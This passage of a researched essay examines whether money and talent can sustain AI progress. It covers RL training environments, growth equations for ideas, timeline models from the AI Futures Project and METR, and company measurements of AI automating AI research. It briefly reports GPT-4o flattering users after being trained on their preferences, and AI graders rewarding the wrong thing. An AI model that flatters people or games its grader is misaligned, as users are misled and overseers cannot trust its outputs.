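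How much work this kind of training can cover therefore depends heavily on how much a job varies between workplaces. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that the biologist's next small task would need another training programme. He argues that people are valuable at work because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job.

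### Work that nobody can repeat

Models have improved much more slowly at computer use (operating websites and applications through their screens) than at coding, even though a computer can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item from an online shop. Patel thinks this is partly because RL needs "grindable" work, which many copies of a model can attempt at once from the same starting point. Developers can copy a software project for this purpose, but if they sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would block them.

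Patel acknowledges other causes of the slow progress in computer use. Models see fewer good images and videos than text in pre-training, and video quickly fills the limited amount of material they can handle at once. OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies for training by January 2026, but Patel still found progress slow later that year. Poor copies could explain this, since an AI company researcher told Barber and Denain that the market was full of buggy, useless ones. If good copies become common and computer use improves quickly, Patel's explanation will look much stronger.

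Training is harder to buy for messy work that nobody can rerun, such as winning a lawsuit, building a company or getting a candidate elected. A simulation allows repetition, but the model learns the rules of the simulation. For example, the best strategy in Vending-Bench 2 depends on prices that real suppliers would be unlikely to accept. Spending more on environments doesn't solve this problem unless someone already knows how the real world would respond.

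### Paying for skills one at a time

The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares this spending to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs in which engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he says companies now pay specialists for worked examples instead and train models to imitate them. He thinks that covering every human skill this way would be "inordinately expensive" and very slow. He also came to expect AGI slightly later, because the need for so much hand-made data suggests that models lack the central ability to learn.

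Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence, and the comparison with expert systems has a weakness. An expert system could apply only the rules its engineers gave it, but a language model starts with broad knowledge from pre-training, and RL can reinforce solutions that no specialist demonstrated. Millidge's point about cost still applies wherever specialists have to write the tasks and rubrics.

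Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them in advance to use Excel is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. But a company that expects such learning in five years can still profit from Excel training that pays for itself in one. Heavy spending on training environments is therefore good evidence that companies don't expect models to learn on the job within a year or so, but weak evidence about 2030.

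Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on data in the coming years because models generalise poorly. He thinks most economically valuable skills hardly appear in existing data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Even the best models succeed only about 30% of the time at complex analyses in bioinformatics, a field he worked on at OpenAI. Ho told Fortune that the easily checked work has been "picked through" and that harder-to-check work is stuck (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). He has founded a company that sells RL datasets, so he would profit if he is right.

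Over five years, $100 billion would be $20 billion a year, under 3% of what the four large firms plan to invest in 2026. If Ho is right about the price, progress can continue despite poor generalisation, but it will be more expensive. However, he points out that most work is hard to turn into tasks that a grader can score. A recording can show how a good analyst did a job, but not whether a different approach would have worked. This suggests that some of the training data will be hard to make however much firms spend.

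### AI graders and AI-built environments

AI companies can reduce the cost of grading by having experts write a rubric once and a model apply it to every attempt. A task attempted 64 times in each of five training runs needs 320 grades. If an expert took ten minutes per grade and earned $90 an hour, grading would cost $4,800, more than double the usual top price for the whole task. The ten minutes are illustrative, but $90 an hour is a realistic rate for a well-paid specialist.

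Developers already use this method. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI trained Deep Research partly on tasks with known answers and partly on tasks that another model graded with a rubric. This partly answers Toner's question about how OpenAI graded browsing. OpenAI also had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for medical answers, and Alibaba used both rules and AI graders to train its Qwen3 model in over 20 fields.

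AI graders can also reward the wrong thing. GPT-4o started flattering its users partly because OpenAI had trained it on their preferences. And like a reward model, a grader with a rubric can't predict whether a business plan will succeed.

AI could also make the environments much cheaper to build. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes software agents that divide the work, with one setting up a project, another writing the tests and a third describing the problem. Other agents break a working system to create repair tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 automatically built environments for everyday activities like shopping, finance and travel. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four methods each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments for command-line work. At $15 per million tokens, that is about 40 cents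 per environment.

These environments are far simpler than a good copy of Slack, and the 40 cents excludes the cost of the researchers' work. But the price difference is so large that AI-built environments could be worthwhile even if only a small fraction were good. However, even if the environments and tasks in the rough bill cost nothing, the total for one kind of work would fall only from $2.5 million to $1.2 million, because the model would still have to practise.

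For the same reason, Erdil and colleagues argue that cheap tasks are a false economy, since a bad task wastes expensive computing power. In August 2025 they predicted that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain later found prices mostly below that. Erdil and colleagues have a commercial interest in the argument because they work at Mechanize, which sells carefully made tasks, but faulty graders are a problem even in well-known collections. OpenAI audited 138 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

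### Sharing the cost among users

A company trains a model once and can then use it for billions of conversations. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts that this makes very inefficient training profitable for common tasks. If $2.5 million of training helps with ten million requests, it costs 25 cents per request. If the same amount is spent on a laboratory's method of preparing slides, which comes up only 1,000 times, it costs $2,500 per request, and asking a biologist would be cheaper. The numbers of requests are illustrative.

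AI companies' revenue has grown rapidly, which is evidence that common tasks are worth a great deal. But many jobs combine common tasks with rare ones, and a company that buys training only for the common ones will improve only part of those jobs. Patel says people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge of one company or situation.

### Could broad coverage produce general skill?

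AI companies are betting, as Amodei does, that RL will generalise once models have practised millions of tasks in thousands of environments. If it does, companies would not have to pay to train models for each kind of work separately.

Some experiments support this. *SPADE* (2026) cites several in which a wider range of checkable environments improved generalisation, including RLVE, whose researchers built 400 environments by hand. *AutoForge* (2025) reports strong generalisation from automatically built environments. These results are more encouraging than those from agents trained in only one or two environments. But the new environments still have automatic graders, so success in them is weak evidence that a model could run a shop.

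People who sell training data are more doubtful. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a large data supplier, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". He also said that AI companies' priorities were diverging, with some concentrating on code and others on business or consumer tasks. If their models' strengths diverge in the same way, this would suggest that models mostly learn what their developers choose to teach. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* goes further and finds no notable signs of generalisation. That claim is too strong, because small models trained on mathematics have repeatedly improved at code.

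Patel considers it an open question whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce a fully general intelligence. Amodei has remarked that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office tasks to building a business, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

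### Learning from deployment

Companies would need to buy training for fewer kinds of work if models could learn from the work they already do for customers. Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes on serving users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet models encounter real organisations and make mistakes that matter while doing it. Millidge suggested to him that copies of a model could work in many jobs, and the developer could regularly train a central model on what they had learned. The biologist's model could then learn how her laboratory prepares slides without anyone building a replica of the laboratory.

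A limited version of this already exists. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses data from its users for training, but its engineers still have to turn those data into tasks with graders. A new employee can learn from one correction or one bad month, but nobody has found a reliable way for a model to do the same.

Developers could also leave the model's parameters unchanged and give it a written record of, say, six months on the job. They have greatly increased how much text a model can use at once, and people who are optimistic about RL expect this to continue. Patel objects that the record would keep growing with every new user, and that the lessons would be lost unless they were eventually stored in the parameters.

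Learning from deployment would probably have diminishing returns too. According to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, but the millionth might learn little new. Patel expected companies to release early versions of this kind of learning in 2026, but thought that reaching a human level could take another five to ten years. If so, companies would have to keep paying for training on each kind of work into the early 2030s, when growth in funding and computing power is also likely to slow.

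## How do forecasters turn research inputs into a forecast?

The simplest forecast extends a past trend. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A forecaster chooses a horizon that would matter, counts the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplies by the doubling time. Going from two hours to 80 hours (two working weeks) takes 5.3 doublings, or just over three years at seven months each.

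The forecast depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to estimate how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, and settled on 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, AI would complete two-week tasks at the start of 2028, and one-month tasks at 80% reliability in about four years. In 2026, Redwood Research put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. At that pace, going from two-hour to two-week tasks takes about a year and a half.

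A trend line also leaves out the causes of the trend. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates revenue as an example. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold a year. If that continued, they would earn $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight but admits that it is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. As a rule of thumb, the group expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which for time horizons means until the early 2030s.

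By then, the money, chips and staff behind the trend will probably be growing more slowly, so a forecaster needs a way to estimate how much progress would slow as a result.

### An equation for the production of ideas

Economists who study growth use an equation that links progress to research. In a general form, it is:

growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. In AI it usually means the efficiency of training methods, so that at A = 10 a developer gets the same result from one chip as from ten chips at A = 1.
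- R is research inputs, such as researchers and computing power for experiments.
- a is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly the pace responds to extra inputs. If λ = 1, doubling the inputs doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the same inputs produce half as much growth each time A doubles.

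Suppose A grows at a steady rate, g_A, while inputs grow at a rate g_R. For the left side of the equation to stay constant, the right side must stay constant too. R^λ grows at the rate λ × g_R, and A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A. These cancel out only if they are equal, which gives:

g_A = (λ / β) × g_R

Steady progress therefore needs steadily growing inputs. If a company keeps its budget and staff constant, its methods still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. The returns parameter, r = λ / β, is the number of doublings of A that eventually result from each doubling of research inputs.

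Suppose research inputs have grown fivefold a year for a long time, and their growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year. Fivefold is roughly how fast Anthropic's spending on computing power for research, training and internal use grew recently. The table shows the factor by which A grows each year, with λ = 1 throughout, β = 1 in the middle column and β = 2 in the last.

| Period | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
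| Each year while inputs grow fivefold | 5.0 times | 2.2 times |
| First year after the slowdown | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Second year | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Third year | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Long run | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

In the five years after the slowdown, A rises 27-fold if r = 1 and about fivefold if r = 0.5. Had inputs kept growing fivefold a year, it would have risen 3,125-fold if r = 1 and 56-fold if r = 0.5. In both cases, the number of doublings a year eventually falls by about three-quarters, because ln 1.5 is about a quarter of ln 5. The returns parameter, r, affects how much progress a company gets for its money, but not the share of that progress that a slowdown eventually removes.

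Progress also takes a few years to fall to the lower rate, because the many researchers and chips already in place keep working on problems that have not yet become much harder. A year or two of good results after spending slows would therefore not show that spending no longer matters.

The equation treats λ as a constant, so doubling the research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however large the effort already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible. It argues that forecasters also need to know how quickly technology increases the amount of research effort people can use at once. This matters for AI companies, whose research budgets multiply within a year. Ten times as many researchers will probably achieve less if they all arrive this year than if they arrive over two decades and can build on each other's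 results.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

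Bloom and colleagues explain in the working paper that preceded the article that they got this figure by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014, then dividing it by the wages of highly skilled workers to find how many researchers the money could have paid for. That number rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. If researchers had stayed as productive as in 1971, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014. Depending on which spending counts as chip research, the increase ranges from eightfold, on the narrowest definition covering the whole industry, to 26-fold on the broadest.

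Chips are a favourable case. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 and estimate β at 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of research effort produced five doublings of density. They estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, so a doubling of effort produces only about 0.3 of a doubling in productivity. Chip research became less productive so quickly because companies expanded it so quickly. AI companies are expanding research much faster. At fivefold growth a year, their research inputs rise 18-fold in under two years, which took the chip industry four decades. If ideas in AI get harder to find at all, companies could feel the effect within a few years.

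Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. The objection is fair as a comment on the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But AI forecasters who extend a trend in time horizons are also predicting exponential growth, so they need to know how much more research effort each doubling takes than the last.

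### How fast do AI methods improve?

AI forecasters measure the growth of A as algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability as methods and data improve. Estimates of this fall range from a factor of about 3 a year to about 60. Training a model to a given level would take a thousandth of the computing power after just over six years at the low estimate, or after 20 months at the high one.

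The range is wide partly because nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Whitfill and colleagues treat it as the growth in time horizons that computing power doesn't explain. They first looked at two families of public models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used the same methods at several sizes. Within a family, the time horizon rose roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.454.

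- A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year.
- To produce that growth with unchanged methods, computing power would have to grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold a year.
- If training computing power actually grew about fourfold, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5.

Their own estimate is also about 3.5 times a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 37. A small error in the power of 0.454 has a large effect. The same calculation would give about 7.5 times a year if the true value were 0.35, and less than 2 if it were 0.6.

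Estimates also differ because they measure different things. Some of the lower ones leave out improvements that developers make after pre-training. The highest ones tend to measure how much less training later developers need to match an existing result. Catching up is easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. Reasoning models may reach a given score with less training but use more computing power for each answer, so an estimate that counts only training overstates the saving.

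Much of this progress probably depended on growing computing power. Developers can imitate a large model only after somebody has paid to train it. Researchers also need large experiments to compare methods, because small ones can give misleading results, as Khatri and colleagues found with RL.

Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI that let us roughly separate the contributions of researchers and computing power. The returns parameter is about 0.95, and the weights in producing ideas are 0.67 for researchers and 0.33 for experimental computing power. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. This calculation assumes that its computing power for experiments grew fivefold.

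- Contribution of computing power: 0.95 × 0.33 × ln 5 = 0.50
- Contribution of researchers: 0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6 = 0.30
- Total: 0.80, or algorithmic progress of e^0.80 = 2.2 times a year

On these figures, more computing power produced over 60% of the improvement in methods. Researchers have twice the weight, but computing power grew much faster. Anyone who argues that clever methods will sustain progress once computing power stops growing has to account for this.

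The returns parameter, r, is very uncertain. If research inputs grow fivefold a year, algorithmic progress of 3 times a year implies r = ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.7, while 60 times a year implies about 2.5. Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that research on this question has so far relied on flawed data and models.

### The AI Futures Model

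The AI Futures Project combines these pieces into a simulation of an AI company. In outline, the calculation has six steps.

1. The forecaster enters expected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
2. The model estimates how much coding people and AI agents do together.
3. It combines that labour with computing power for experiments and with "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The result is total research effort.
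4. An equation like the one above converts research effort into more efficient software, with each gain harder than the last.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training computing power gives "effective compute", which serves as the measure of capability.
6. More capable AI does more of the coding and research, and the calculation repeats from the second step.

The forecasters repeat this calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a range of dates. Some of the values come from data, and the rest are what the group calls intuitive guesses.

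How a model treats inputs makes a large difference to the date it predicts. The group's earlier model, from April 2025, predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027 when run with median values. The December 2025 version predicted December 2031. The earlier model implicitly assumed that exponential gains in software efficiency do not get harder to achieve. Correcting that and lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone added about two years. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, as did counting experiments as an input. Updated values for other quantities added the remaining year. The group says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

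The model also needs a milestone to forecast. The main one is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate how capable such a system must be.

- **Time horizon:** the forecasters guess how long a coding task an Automated Coder could complete, and extend METR's trend to that length. It is unclear what length is right, or whether any finite length would be enough.
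- **Coding uplift:** they estimate how many times faster AI makes the company's engineers, and extend that trend. The group prefers this method.
- **Revenue:** they guess how much the leading company would be earning when it reached the milestone. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combined from many benchmarks.

A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. If engineers work at twice their old speed, the uplift is 2 and the extra output is 2 − 1 = 1. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo assumes that this extra output doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20. The extra output must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

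Measurements of the present uplift differ widely. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only the starting point.

| Uplift today | Basis | Time to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. The survey's figure is probably too high. Even so, the dates differ by less than three years. The doubling time matters at least as much. If it is ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's starting point leads to early 2030. His five months is a compromise between surveys of Anthropic staff, which imply about 3.5 months after a correction, and his colleagues' view that growth is slower.

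All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo a little more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the key values for each method, and all three versions use the same model with the same forecasts of computing power and staff. The group says it tried, with one exception, not to look at results while choosing the values, but acknowledges that its members may have favoured dates they already believed. One member, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. With his own values, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

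The forecasts have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Two assumptions matter especially for RL. The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, although useful practice tasks could become scarce before good methods do. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moves his dates later partly for this reason. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out government limits and pauses like those of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

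### What if computing power grows more slowly?

Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, ask what happens to time horizons if growth in computing power slows. They assume that better methods come only from experiments, and that experiments are limited by computing power rather than by researchers. If a company also devotes constant shares of its computing power to training and experiments, the growth rate of its time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of its total research computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the time horizon.

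The forecasters reconstructed OpenAI's past research computing power from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future years, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2029. Slower growth in computing power would delay that to 2033, and would delay 80% reliability on one-month tasks by seven years.

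More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the path to them falls in the slow period. Suppose that horizons double every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives on time, after 35 months. One ten doublings away takes 104 months instead of 70, a delay of almost three years. At 15 doublings, the delay is almost six years.

The weak point is inferring a cause from a shared trend. OpenAI's computing power and its time horizons both grew steadily from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, and any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will look proportional. The Llama and Qwen models provide a partial check because they differ in computing power but not in method. A single slope fits their 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently the developers used their computing power. But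 these are only two families of models, and the gains level off slightly among the largest models. If that levelling-off is real, slower growth in computing power would delay one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two.

Adding researchers to the calculation changes the result little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast dates are probably too late, because they assume that horizons double every seven months, and horizons grew faster than that in 2025. But even this faster growth would slow if the inputs grew more slowly.

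METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also assumes that growth in inputs will slow. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, with growth gradually falling to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. It also assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Even so, the model's median date for AI doing 99% of AI research and development is 2032, a much earlier date for a more demanding milestone.

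The difference comes from AI doing research. If AI kept doing the same amount of research, the middle of METR's parameter ranges would imply the following long-run growth in software efficiency.

| Growth in inputs | Software efficiency each year |
|---|---|
| Until 2029 | 3.4 times |
| 2030 | 2.2 times |
| 2058 | 1.3 times |

In METR's full model, AI takes over more and more research tasks and people concentrate on the few that remain, which makes up for the slower growth in human researchers and chips. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that extra research labour, human or artificial, cannot speed up progress while computing power is scarce. Choosing between their delays and METR's 2032 forecast therefore depends on how far AI labour can substitute for scarce computing power.

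### Can a forecast include an idea nobody has had?

The equation for ideas describes average returns over many problems. A company working on hundreds of problems at once can make steady progress overall because its successes make up for its failures. But the average is a poor guide to how long any single problem will take, and generalisation may be a single problem.

In Bloom and colleagues' data, individual cases can depart far from the average. Among 469 companies they could follow over three decades, research productivity fell on average by a factor of nine, yet it rose at 12% of them and stayed roughly constant at fewer than 5%. In some areas of cancer research, it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. A forecaster who applied the average to any of these cases could have been badly wrong in either direction.

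Sceptics doubt that anyone can say how much money or talent is enough to keep AI progress going. Forecasters can plot computing power, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a missing idea will take two years, 20 or 200 to find. More chips let a company test more ideas at once, but that helps little if it has few ideas worth testing.

The usual reply is that a forecast needs only a probability, and that forecasters can estimate the chance that somebody finds the idea within five years without knowing what it is or when it will come. Kokotajlo has considered modelling new paradigms this way, as a percentage chance each year that the trend changes slope. If discoveries arrive at random, T years apart on average, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T).

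80,000 Hours estimates that a new driver of progress appears every year or two and a deeper advance about once a decade. Setting T to 1.5 years gives a 96% chance of a discovery within five years, while setting it to 10 years gives 39%. If extra money and researchers halved the ten years to five, the chance would rise to 63%. So continued progress looks almost certain if the generalisation problem needs only another ordinary driver, but quite doubtful if it needs an advance as deep as the network design behind today's models.

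Since nobody knows which it is, a forecaster has to weigh both possibilities. Suppose T is equally likely to be three years or 30. The chance of a solution within five years is 48%. If five years pass without one, the forecaster should be 82% confident that T is 30 years, and the chance for the next five years drops to 27%. Evidence can therefore correct the forecast, but only slowly. The initial 48% depends on the assumption that the two values are equally likely, which spending and staff figures can't confirm. The reply shows that forecasting an unsolved problem is possible, but it gives little reason to trust a precise number.

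Some forecasters express this doubt in very wide ranges. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. He is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. He finds two limits plausible, difficulty learning on the job and difficulty learning from little data, but he is not sure that AI needs either ability to speed up AI research dramatically.

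METR states its conclusion more firmly, saying that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. It defines a wall as growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030 while nobody finds a better network design and companies find nothing new on which they can usefully spend their resources. It adds that even one or two new things to scale could keep progress going. The argument from money and talent is supposed to show that companies will find such things. Citing METR's date as evidence for this would be circular, because the date already assumes that progress does not hit such a wall.

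## Do better models add to the research effort?

People who argue that money and talent can keep AI progress going also count increasingly capable models as a resource. In 2026, AI models write most of the code at leading AI companies and run many of the experiments. It is less clear that this has made capability progress much faster. Models are still worse than good researchers at choosing research directions, and their experiments need scarce computing power.

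### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If anything, 80% is too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and the remainder includes automatically generated files.

AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up the work by as much. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

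In September the company added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

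According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic's product was grading its own contribution. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, since many tasks could have moved from just below level 4 to just above it.

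The index measures who does the work but not how long it takes, so Ghaffary goes too far in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by calling the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models.

OpenAI similarly said in its September post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

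The most useful figure would be AI's effect on the pace of progress itself. Claude writes most of the code and staff feel several times more productive, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with that model in September, found no sustained doubling of that pace that it could attribute to AI.

### Choosing the next step

Models are strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results don't mean real training would speed up 52-fold.

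To test judgement, Anthropic looked at sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher suggested the better step. This judge rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%.

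Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, so it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If these two samples represent all the decisions in a project, and researchers go wrong in a fifth of them, the model would have the better suggestion in 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% = 29% of cases. It would be ahead in most cases only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A researcher who always took Claude's advice would probably do worse, but one who asked for it when stuck might do better. The rise from 51% to 64% is encouraging, but with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

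### Research without a score

Models can also run whole projects if their results have a clear score. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

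Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no such score. They took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table have shifted away from what a model learned. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. A researcher from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

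Both reviewers rejected the work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in technical errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the human researchers.

The agents failed when their first ideas did not work. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting shifted data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

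Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made a different mistake with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, over months rather than days. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Companies have since released stronger models, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

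Nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, and this matters more for the argument from money and talent. If most progress comes from improving a known score, the agents' failures at open-ended research matter little.

### Faster coding and faster research

Coding is only part of research, so faster coding speeds up research as a whole by a smaller factor. If coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Amdahl's law describes this limit. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of the work that AI speeds up.

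| Share of research time that AI makes ten times faster | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |

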